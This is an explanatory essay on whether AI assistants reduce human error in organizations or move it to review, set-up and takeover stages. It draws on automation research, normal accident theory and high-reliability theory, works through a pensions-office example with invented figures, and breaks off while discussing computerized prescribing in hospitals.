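# Do AI Assistants Reduce Human Error in Organizations or Move It Elsewhere?

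## What does it mean for human error to move instead of shrink?

An AI assistant is a system, today usually built on a language model, that drafts, advises or acts on a worker's behalf. Organizations adopt assistants to save time and reduce mistakes. People tire, skip lines and misremember rules, so giving part of their work to a machine should reduce errors. Psychologists and engineers who study automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, have doubted that reasoning for more than forty years. In process plants and cockpits, and later in hospitals, they saw people keep making mistakes after the machine arrived, but at different points in the work. A relocation of error is this change in the stage at which human mistakes enter. The total number of mistakes may fall, rise or stay the same.

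Take a clerk in a pensions office who answers letters about payments. Until last year the clerk read each file, worked out the amount due and wrote the reply. Now an assistant reads the file and drafts the reply, and the clerk reads the draft and sends it. The clerk has turned into a reviewer, a person who must check or approve the assistant's output before it takes effect. Misread files and slips of arithmetic are now mostly the assistant's. The mistakes left to people can enter at five points:

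1. Setting the assistant up. Somebody writes its instructions and loads the payment rules, and may load last year's rates.
2. Giving it information. The clerk attaches the wrong file, or forgets the note of a phone call that changes the case.
3. Accepting its output. The draft states a wrong amount and the clerk sends it, or the draft is right and the clerk "corrects" it.
4. Watching it run. If the office lets the assistant send routine letters itself, the assistant is an agent, and the clerk only keeps an eye on a queue.
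5. Taking over when it fails. The assistant goes down in the busiest week, and the clerk writes letters by hand for the first time in a year.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) discusses a similar list for aviation, the five roles that Thomas Sheridan identified for a person supervising an automatic system: planning, teaching (giving the system instructions), monitoring, intervening and learning. Pilots make errors in all five. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in another mode, in which the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. A pilot flying by hand can also descend too steeply, but not by entering a number in the wrong mode. Errors in learning can happen in offices too. A clerk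 who has seen two hundred good drafts of routine letters may wrongly conclude that the assistant is just as good at unusual ones.

### Kinds of error

*Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* quotes the psychologist James Reason's definition of error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal". The definition doesn't mention blame, and it covers errors by the manager who chose the assistant's settings as well as errors by the clerk, since the manager also had a plan.

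*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) sorts failures by how long they take to do harm. An active failure, such as sending the wrong letter, is a mistake by the person doing the work that has an immediate effect. A latent failure is a flaw that earlier decisions left in the system, and it does harm only when other conditions arise. The outdated rates are a latent failure because they do no harm until a case depends on a rate that has changed.

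Reason backed the distinction with figures from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. At least 92% of these were human, counting faults in design and manufacture, but operators initiated only about 8%. Most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. The 8% appears to cover only failures to follow a procedure, so it excludes operators' slips caused by a bad procedure. Another analyst could classify those slips differently. Offices also differ from reactors, where layers of safety devices stop most single slips before they matter. Still, the figures suggest looking beyond the front line for sources of error. An assistant takes over part of the front-line work, and the people who choose and configure it join the group in which Reason found most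 of the causes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the machine, as when the clerk sends a wrong amount. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. These are harder to see from outside. For example, the draft lacks the deadline for an appeal, and the clerk does not think to look for one.

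In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with the help of software alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group with no software.

Writers on aviation sometimes use these terms more loosely. Olson reports that errors of commission have fallen in automated cockpits while errors of omission have risen, but counts any incorrect control action as "commission", whether or not a machine advised it. In other words, pilots take fewer wrong actions with the controls but more often fail to step in. For current AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary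 with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A figure for automation bias measured in a hospital therefore can't be assumed to apply in a pensions office.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why errors move. It is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and wants to remove that person from the system. But designers also make errors, which become operating problems, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit a person. They are often the hard cases, and the operator may get little support in doing them.

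The operator's main remaining duties are watching the machine and taking over from it. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that sense. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Takeovers also happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than usual from an operator who now has less.

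Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also a logical problem, because the organization installed the machine to make better decisions than the operator and now asks the operator to check them. If the machine works faster and takes in more factors than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

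The case that error moves rests on an argument and supporting studies, without a count of errors before and after automation. Bainbridge claimed that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" the problems with the operator. She also said that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret. She gave good reasons to expect errors to move, but left open whether the total would rise or fall.

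The clerk is under less time pressure than Bainbridge's operators, because a letter can wait while somebody thinks, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The clerk could check every amount against the file, but doing that properly takes nearly as long as writing the letter. The office bought the assistant to save that time, so a busy office will be tempted to skimp on checking. The point about leftover tasks applies almost unchanged. If the assistant handles the simple letters and the clerk gets the disputed divorces, the clerk's own error rate may rise because the cases are harder, even if the clerk has lost no skill. Anyone comparing the clerk's record before and after the assistant's introduction has to allow for that.

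Workers notice the change themselves. In *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of people who use language models in their jobs, one worker described feeling like "just an interface for code that's already been written". Deciding when to use the tool had also become a task in itself.

### Why a machine is not a plain substitute

The reasoning Bainbridge attacked goes back at least to 1951, when Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors engineering, proposed comparing people and machines on each function and assigning it to whichever does it better. Engineers came to call the result a MABA-MABA list, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". It rests on what Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, call the substitution principle, the assumption that adding a new device to a system will have only the intended effects. They reply that substitution works only where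 the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. A clerk and an AI assistant don't meet the first condition, because they interact all day.

Dekker and Woods (2002) had made the same objection more forcefully in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* They argued that dividing up work by asking who does what cannot succeed, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines. In an operating-room study that Hollnagel and Dekker retell, for example, hospitals had introduced a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before every procedure, technicians had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a window and call up that window to get a usable blood-pressure display. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. No comparison of human and machine abilities would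 have included this setup work, and each step is a new opportunity for error.

People can make more errors with a reliable computer aid than without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), there were 80 student volunteers, and half of them had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Trained staff might behave differently from students in a basic simulator, but the result shows that we can't work out how well a person and an aid will perform together from how well each performs alone.

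AI has revived the objection. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), for instance, applies both Bainbridge's ironies and the "substitution myth" to designers of user interfaces. But the objection can be taken too far, because however much the assistant changes the clerk's job, somebody can still count the wrong letters the office sends out. The objection does rule out testing the assistant and the clerk separately and then combining the results.

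### Counting what remains

Four rates are enough for a first account if they are measured in real work with the assistant in place. The unaided error rate *h* is the share of cases that people get wrong on their own. The assistant's error rate *a* is the share of cases that it gets wrong. The catch rate *c* is the share of the assistant's errors that the reviewer detects and stops. The false correction rate *w* is the share of the assistant's correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones.

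A wrong letter can now leave the office in two ways. Either the draft was wrong and the reviewer missed it, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *c*) of all cases, or the draft was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*w*. The remaining error rate is the sum:

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The assistant has reduced error if this sum is below *h*. The figures in the following table are invented and only illustrate how the sum works.

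| Invented figures | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate, *h* | 8% | 8% |
| Assistant error rate, *a* | 5% | 12% |
| Catch rate, *c* | 40% | 30% |
| False correction rate, *w* | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts that get through | 3.00% | 8.40% |
| Right drafts that the reviewer spoils | 0.95% | 0.88% |
| Remaining error rate | 3.95% | 9.28% |

The first office has halved its error rate, while the second office's rate has risen. To get back to its old error rate, the second office needs a catch rate of 1 − (*h* − (1 − *a*)*w*)/*a*, which is about 41%. For the first office the same expression is negative, so the assistant would make fewer errors than the unaided clerk even if the reviewer caught none. An office therefore depends on its reviewer mainly when the assistant makes more errors than the people it replaced.

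False corrections matter more as the assistant gets better, even though they look negligible in the table. Per 1,000 letters, the first office's reviewer stops 20 wrong drafts and spoils 9.5 right ones, which cancels nearly half the benefit of review. If the assistant improved until it got only 1% of letters wrong and the reviewer stayed the same, the reviewer would stop 4 wrong drafts per 1,000 and spoil almost 10 right ones. The office would then send fewer wrong letters if it skipped the review.

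Before the assistant, clerks in the first office got 80 of every 1,000 letters wrong, all while writing them. Now they get 39.5 wrong. In 30 of these the clerk accepted a bad draft, and in the other 9.5 the clerk introduced an error into a good one. Human error has fallen by about half, and all of what remains happens in review instead of writing. The assistant has both reduced and relocated error here, so there is no need to choose between the two descriptions.

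The assistant also makes letters quicker to write, so an office may send more of them. If the first office goes from 1,000 letters to 3,000, its wrong letters rise from 80 to about 119, even though the error rate has halved. Once the volume more than roughly doubles, the office sends more wrong letters than it did before. The team that handles complaints will then have more work, but the office may reasonably accept 39 more mistakes if the extra letters go to people who used to wait months for any answer.

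Neither the rate nor the count of errors measures how serious each one is. *Reflections on Human Error*, looking back on two decades of automatic devices in cockpits and elsewhere, warned that the altered human role may lead to "fewer, but more critical errors". In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Performance improved overall, though practice from the first round may explain a little of the improvement. However, at a rate of about 7%, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. An office that tracked only how often its experts gave in to bad advice would have missed this effect, so rate, count,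 severity and stage each need to be measured separately.

### What the formula leaves out

A reviewer's catch rate can change. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a machine had run acceptably for a long time, which ties *c* to *a*. If the first office's assistant halved its error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but the clerk came to trust the drafts and stopped catching any errors, the remaining rate would be about 3.5%, only slightly below the earlier 3.95%.

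*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) offers a way to separate these effects. The immediate effect is the effect of getting the machine's advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between having had the advice all along and getting it for the first time now. The two add up to the global effect, which is the difference between always having the advice and never having it. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice after long use, like the clerk on the day of the outage, with people who never had it. Of the 274 randomized trials of such advice that the paper reviews, only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use. A reviewer's catch rate in a short trial may therefore no longer hold six months later. The paper's definitions cover only single recommendations from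 an algorithm that stays the same, which excludes many language models, though Wang and Baiocchi think the same ideas apply to them.

Two smaller details can bias the comparison. If a supervisor used to check the clerk's letters, *h* has to be the error rate after that check, or the old way of working looks worse than it was. A "catch" also counts in the formula only if the reviewer corrects the mistake, so replacing one wrong amount with another doesn't count.

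The largest omission is the set-up error. The formula treats errors in different letters as independent, but a wrong table of rates makes every letter that uses it wrong in the same way. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each year there is a one in a hundred chance of a set-up mistake that spoils all 3,000 letters. That adds an average of 30 wrong letters a year, or one percentage point. In most years there would be none for an audit to find, but in a rare year 3,000 people would get the wrong amount. The reviewer is unlikely to catch the mistake, because a clerk who checks the draft against the same table will find that they agree. Identical errors are easier to repair, though, because one complaint can expose the whole batch, whereas somebody has to find eighty unrelated slips one at a time.

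Set-up errors are also harder for people to catch because the results may not appear right away. Bainbridge noted that operators working by hand often see the results of an action within seconds and correct their own mistakes, but that people make the same types of errors when they set up automatic equipment without adequate feedback. Olson notes that a flight crew may enter navigation data before taxiing and see no effect until many hours into the flight. Similarly, a wrong rate can remain in the clerk's assistant for months. Researchers disagree about whether organizations can reliably find such flaws before they do harm. According to normal accident theory, some will get past any precaution, while research on high-reliability organizations describes ones that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious failures.

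## What do the two main theories of organizational accidents predict?

Normal accident theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and then extended its argument to other industries in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow held that in some systems, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody planned for, and that the combination can defeat every safeguard. He called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it is very rare. He compared it to dying, which is normal even though each person does it only once.

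Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. Typical signs are a component that several others depend on, feedback loops, and instruments that measure what matters only indirectly. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a fault at one station visibly affects the next. Even in a complex system, most interactions are linear. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work puts the share at perhaps 90%, compared with 99% in a linear system.

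Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack between steps to stop a failure from spreading. The steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, only one method works, and there are few spare supplies or people. Staff in a loosely coupled system can often improvise a substitute for whatever has failed, but in a tightly coupled system the designers must have provided one in advance.

Perrow put the two properties on a chart and placed whole industries on it:

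| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies, mining |

Only systems at the top right, which combine complex interactions with tight coupling, are dangerous in Perrow's sense. When a dam fails, people understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a dean can reverse a bad decision a week later. Before it bought an assistant, the pensions office belonged somewhere in the loosely coupled bottom row.

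The theory is about what Perrow called system accidents. He distinguished them from component failure accidents, in which one thing breaks and the consequences follow in a foreseeable order. Component failure accidents are far more common. According to the *Book Review*, Perrow guessed that only 5 to 10% of accidents at nuclear plants were system accidents.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and backup pumps started up to remove it. But maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of those pumps two days earlier.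 A repair tag was hanging over one of the two lights that would have shown this, and no one noticed the closed valves for eight minutes.

Meanwhile pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room, which the plant had added after the same valve failed before, indicated that it was closed. As Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close, which it had. All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and the light) came within the first thirteen seconds.

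Cooling water then escaped through the relief valve for more than two hours. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. That level was high and rising, and the operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the emergency water. But the core was becoming uncovered, and about half of it melted. Only a small amount of radiation escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

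In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow stressed that the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures alone, and three of the failures had happened before. A presidential commission blamed the operators more than anyone else. Consultants to the NRC disagreed and blamed the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow thought cutting back the water was an error only in hindsight, because the operators could not tell which kind of leak they had.

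Perrow makes a good case that the operators at Three Mile Island were not to blame, but a weaker case that the accident was inevitable. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. Their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo asking it to warn the other plants. The memo circulated within the company for months, and the company sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident.

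Perrow answered that power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could tell beforehand which ones would matter. Within months of being issued, the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts changed them back to something close to the old ones. But the memo described the same mistake the operators later made, so it is hard to accept that no organization could have used it.

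### When safeguards add ways to fail

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is redundancy, such as backups and alarms. Perrow objected that every addition is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's point about this case and add that redundancy encourages people to take more risks.

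*Normal Accidents* gives another example from NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A device there continuously sent test messages to show that the line to the command posts was open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning but listed zero missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero changed to a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD had no monitor showing what the device was sending.

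This case supports Perrow because the alarm came from a check on the line, but it also shows redundancy working. NORAD recognized the alarm as false in less than three minutes because its satellites and radar, which did not depend on the faulty chip, had not picked up a launch. So Perrow's objection is strongest against a safeguard that shares parts or information with the thing it guards, or whose own failure looks like the danger it is supposed to detect.

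Engineers can also make a system safer without adding anything to it. Dulac and colleagues mention replacing hazardous materials, removing unnecessary complexity and using plugs that fit only the right socket. Similarly, the pensions office could prevent the assistant from changing anyone's bank details instead of adding a second check on every change. Perrow came to a similar view in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), which recommends building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next.

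Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite ways of running an organization. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole, so they have to make the decisions, often in advance, in a manual. In a complex system, the people next to the equipment may be the only ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual. A nuclear plant needs both central control and this freedom, and Perrow wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". An office with an AI agent would have a similar problem. Managers would want to set central rules for what the agent may do, because it acts too fast for anyone to consult them. But a clerk who notices that letters to widows are coming out wrong would need permission to overrule the agent.

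### Organizations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations do hazardous work every day but have few accidents. In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began to study such organizations. They looked at air traffic control, electricity grids, nuclear power plants and US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts granted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory, but they were interested in the exceptions.

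The carriers were the most surprising case. Air traffic control and electricity companies rely on long training and stable teams, but a carrier has a young and largely inexperienced crew, and half of its officers leave each year. A carrier also has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues found that it worked much more flexibly from day to day than they had expected. According to La Porte and Paula Consolini, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversaw them.

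Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals don't account for how many aircraft were flying. The Navy also gained better equipment over its history, such as angled flight decks and mirror landing systems, so the crews' habits can explain only part of the improvement.

The organizational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, with David Obstfeld, later boiled the findings down to five habits. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists practices that go with each:

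1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff report all mistakes and study near misses. They treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. Reluctance to simplify. The organization holds adversarial reviews and rotates people between jobs, so that somebody is likely to offer a second explanation of an odd event. NASA's managers did the opposite before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when they treated a strike by a piece of foam as just another of the debris strikes they had seen before.
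3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always keeps track of the whole operation and asks whether the known inputs explain what the system is doing.
4. Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises, including how to put together a new team on the spot.
5. Deference to expertise. Decisions go to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt operations.

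In the pensions office, the first habit would mean logging the wrong drafts that clerks catch as well as the wrong letters that go out. The third would mean looking at the week's letters as a group and asking why refusals have doubled. The list leaves out some things other writers consider essential. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on this research, points to top managers who put safety before cost and a safety executive who is independent of production. An office could regularly review its near misses and still give its clerks far too little time to read each draft.

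### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. These cases should have favored high-reliability theory, since the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate.

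Sagan added two explanations that Perrow had not developed much. People in these organizations had limited time and information, so they often matched problems with whatever solution was at hand. Groups within the system also had their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective, and the organizations often learned nothing from their accidents or drew the wrong lessons. Such interests are a serious problem for the habit of reporting failures, because people will report failures only if doing so doesn't hurt them.

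High-reliability theorists can reasonably reply that a long list of human blunders doesn't refute them. They claim that a well-designed organization can make up for human weaknesses and, as Sagan acknowledged, they don't assume that people are perfectly rational. They can also point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues remark in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the same near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of good defenses. Deciding between these readings would take a comparison with similar organizations that lacked high-reliability habits, and there is only one US nuclear weapons system.

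### Loose definitions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, and her colleagues think the debate has lasted so long because neither side defined its terms carefully. Perrow gave examples of complexity and coupling instead of ways to measure them, and he placed whole industries on the chart even though designs differ within an industry. He admitted that some placements might rest on a rough idea of how often each industry has accidents. If so, the chart can't also be evidence that complex, tightly coupled industries have more accidents.

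Some of Leveson and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They point out that aircraft have a low accident rate and mining a high one, even though Perrow placed aircraft in the dangerous corner of his chart. But Perrow's theory is about system accidents, and mining can kill many people through ordinary component failures. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow rated as linear and loosely coupled, but his chart lists chemical plants separately, in the dangerous corner.

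Their criticism of the high-reliability school is stronger. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley group studied carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft. If these systems were never tightly coupled, their good safety records don't contradict Perrow. La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which doesn't sound like interactive complexity. But Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody can know every task needed to keep a carrier's aircraft flying safely. Both statements may be true, since a crew can understand each machine well while no single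 person understands the whole operation.

Letting anyone stop the work, as when a sailor can abort a carrier landing, is a good rule only where stopping is safe. Aborting a carrier landing leaves the aircraft in a safe state, and there is usually little other traffic around. At a busy airport, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

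Leveson and colleagues also argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander, a space probe, crashed although all its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines. In the pensions office, an assistant that correctly applies last year's rates would likewise be reliable but unsafe.

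### What follows for AI assistants

How tightly an AI assistant is coupled depends mostly on what happens to its output. A draft letter that a clerk reads before sending is loosely coupled. The clerk can leave it until tomorrow, ask a colleague or write the letter by hand, and a wrong draft harms nobody until someone sends it. An agent that changes a pensioner's bank details and immediately releases a payment is tightly coupled, because it leaves no time to catch a mistake before the money goes out.

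Drafting assistants and agents differ less in interactive complexity than in coupling. Both use one set of instructions and one table of rates for every case, and Perrow counted shared components like these as a sign of complexity. With either one, the clerk sees the result but not how the assistant arrived at it, and nobody fully understands how a language model produces its output. On Perrow's chart, a drafting assistant therefore moves the office to the right, toward more complex interactions, while an agent also moves it up, toward tighter coupling.

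Coupling can also change over time. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2007) describes Scott Snook's study of a 1994 accident in which US fighter jets shot down two US helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook concluded that an organization can be loosely coupled most of the time and become tightly coupled in rare situations. A queue of drafts usually has enough slack to be loosely coupled, but it loses that slack if 3,000 letters must go out by Friday and each clerk has only a few seconds per draft.

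Normal accident theory predicts that the rare, large accidents will occur mainly with agents, involve several small faults or oddities at once, and often have safeguards among their causes. It predicts little about the everyday error rate. Under the theory, a wrong amount that a clerk overlooks is a component failure, however often it happens.

Suppose an agent keeps pensioners' addresses up to date, and the office adds a fraud check that freezes payments whenever an address changes shortly before payday. One month the postal service revises its codes. The agent updates 40,000 addresses, and the check freezes the pensions of everyone affected. Both the agent and the check have done what the office wanted them to do. A reviewer who looked at the address changes one at a time would have approved them all.

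The high-reliability school would predict differences between offices that use the same assistant. Errors should decrease where clerks can report small failures without fear of punishment and where the person who knows the rules can overrule a manager who wants the queue cleared. With the outdated table of rates, for example, the first clerk in such an office to notice an odd amount would report it, and somebody would ask whether other letters had the same fault. Elsewhere, the clerk might correct that one letter and move on.

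There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this research to AI. First, the organizations the Berkeley group studied had stable technology that they understood well, whereas an office may get a new version of its language model several times a year. Second, the right to stop the machine works better for drafting assistants than for agents. Switching off a drafting assistant only slows the office down, but stopping an agent halfway through a payment run may leave some people without a pension that month.

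Dietterich, a computer scientist, applied the high-reliability research to AI more directly and argued that organizations should not deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. Over 15 deployments, for example, a face recognition system led police in South Wales to 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all its alarms. Dietterich could imagine a police force coping with this if people carefully checked every alarm, but an officer with a body camera who is facing someone believed to be armed has no time to check. In Perrow's terms, the same software is loosely coupled in the first setting and tightly coupled in the second.

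Dietterich also proposed that AI systems watch the human team for signs such as overconfidence or reduced attention, and have the power to halt operations when they detect them. Perrow's argument gives a reason to be wary of this, because the monitor would be another component that few people understand, and it could stop the work at the worst moment by misreading a tired but competent crew. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) draw on both theories in a framework for assessing the risks of AI applications. They recommend looking at the properties of the system around an accident instead of searching for one root cause. This seems sensible, but it doesn't settle which theory to follow when they disagree about adding a safeguard.

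### What would count against each theory

The two theories disagree less than the debate suggests, because good habits could halve an office's everyday errors and still leave it open to a rare system accident. They conflict over whether good habits and extra checks can prevent such accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

Normal accident theory would lose support if agents of this kind ran for many years in many organizations, with safeguards that steadily reduced serious accidents and seldom helped to cause one. It would also lose support if serious accidents were just as common with drafting assistants as with agents, after adjusting for the number of cases and their stakes. A few years without a serious accident at one office would not count against the theory, because it predicts that these accidents are rare. Researchers would also have to rate each system's complexity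 and coupling before looking at its accidents, to avoid the circularity that Perrow admitted.

The theory could also escape refutation through the way its defenders classify accidents. Perrow judged Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima to be avoidable failures of management or design, so none of them counts as a normal accident. These judgments may well be right. But if investigators can nearly always find a manager who ignored a warning, as they could at Three Mile Island, a defender can decide afterwards whether almost any accident counts as normal. Perrow did take contrary evidence seriously at least once. Many small systems failed when computers had to handle the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

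A different weakness of the high-reliability school is that it chose its cases because they were successful. Organizations with bad records might have the same habits. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organization still in business would meet this standard, and that landings on aircraft carriers have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

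A fair test would rate the habits of many offices that use the same assistant on similar cases, then compare their errors over the following year. If the offices with the best habits did no better, that would count against the theory. An independent audit would have to count the errors, because an office that encourages people to report mistakes will have more reports even if it makes fewer mistakes. For agents, the comparison would need to cover enough offices and years to include some rare accidents. Automated trading, which is fast, closely connected and well recorded, comes closer to providing that evidence than any office does.

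## What happened to mistakes when hospitals computerized prescribing?

Researchers have counted mistakes in hospitals before and after the switch to computerized order entry. With this system, a doctor enters a drug order on a computer, which sends it to the pharmacists and nurses, instead of writing it on a paper chart. Pharmacists from outside the ward can review each order, whether electronic or on paper, and record what is wrong with it.

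These systems offer prewritten orders and default doses, which the doctor can accept or change, and many warn about dangerous drug combinations. Most are not AI and do not decide on a treatment, but a doctor using one is already partly in the same position as the pensions clerk who is given a draft.

### The path of an order

When prescribing is done on paper, the doctor writes down the drug, the dose, the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and the times. A pharmacist may check the chart. A nurse reads it, gives the drug and signs for it. The pharmacist's check isn't always dependable. At the two Sydney teaching hospitals described in *The safety of electronic prescribing* (Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues, 2013), pharmacists visited the wards only during business hours on weekdays, and nurses could give a drug before a pharmacist had seen the order.

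With order entry, the doctor opens the patient's record, picks a drug from a menu, and then either selects a complete prewritten order or fills in the details. Each step removes some errors and makes others possible:

| Step | Errors that order entry can remove | Errors that it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the patient | Incomplete name or date of birth | Ordering in the record of the previous patient, or of the next name on the list |
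| Choosing the drug | Illegible or abbreviated names | Clicking on the drug above or below the right one |
| Setting dose and times | Missing dose, route or frequency | Leaving an unsuitable default, or picking the wrong unit |
| Changing an order | Confusing crossings-out | Adding a new order without canceling the old one |
| Checking and giving the drug | Misreading the handwriting | Trusting an order because it looks complete |

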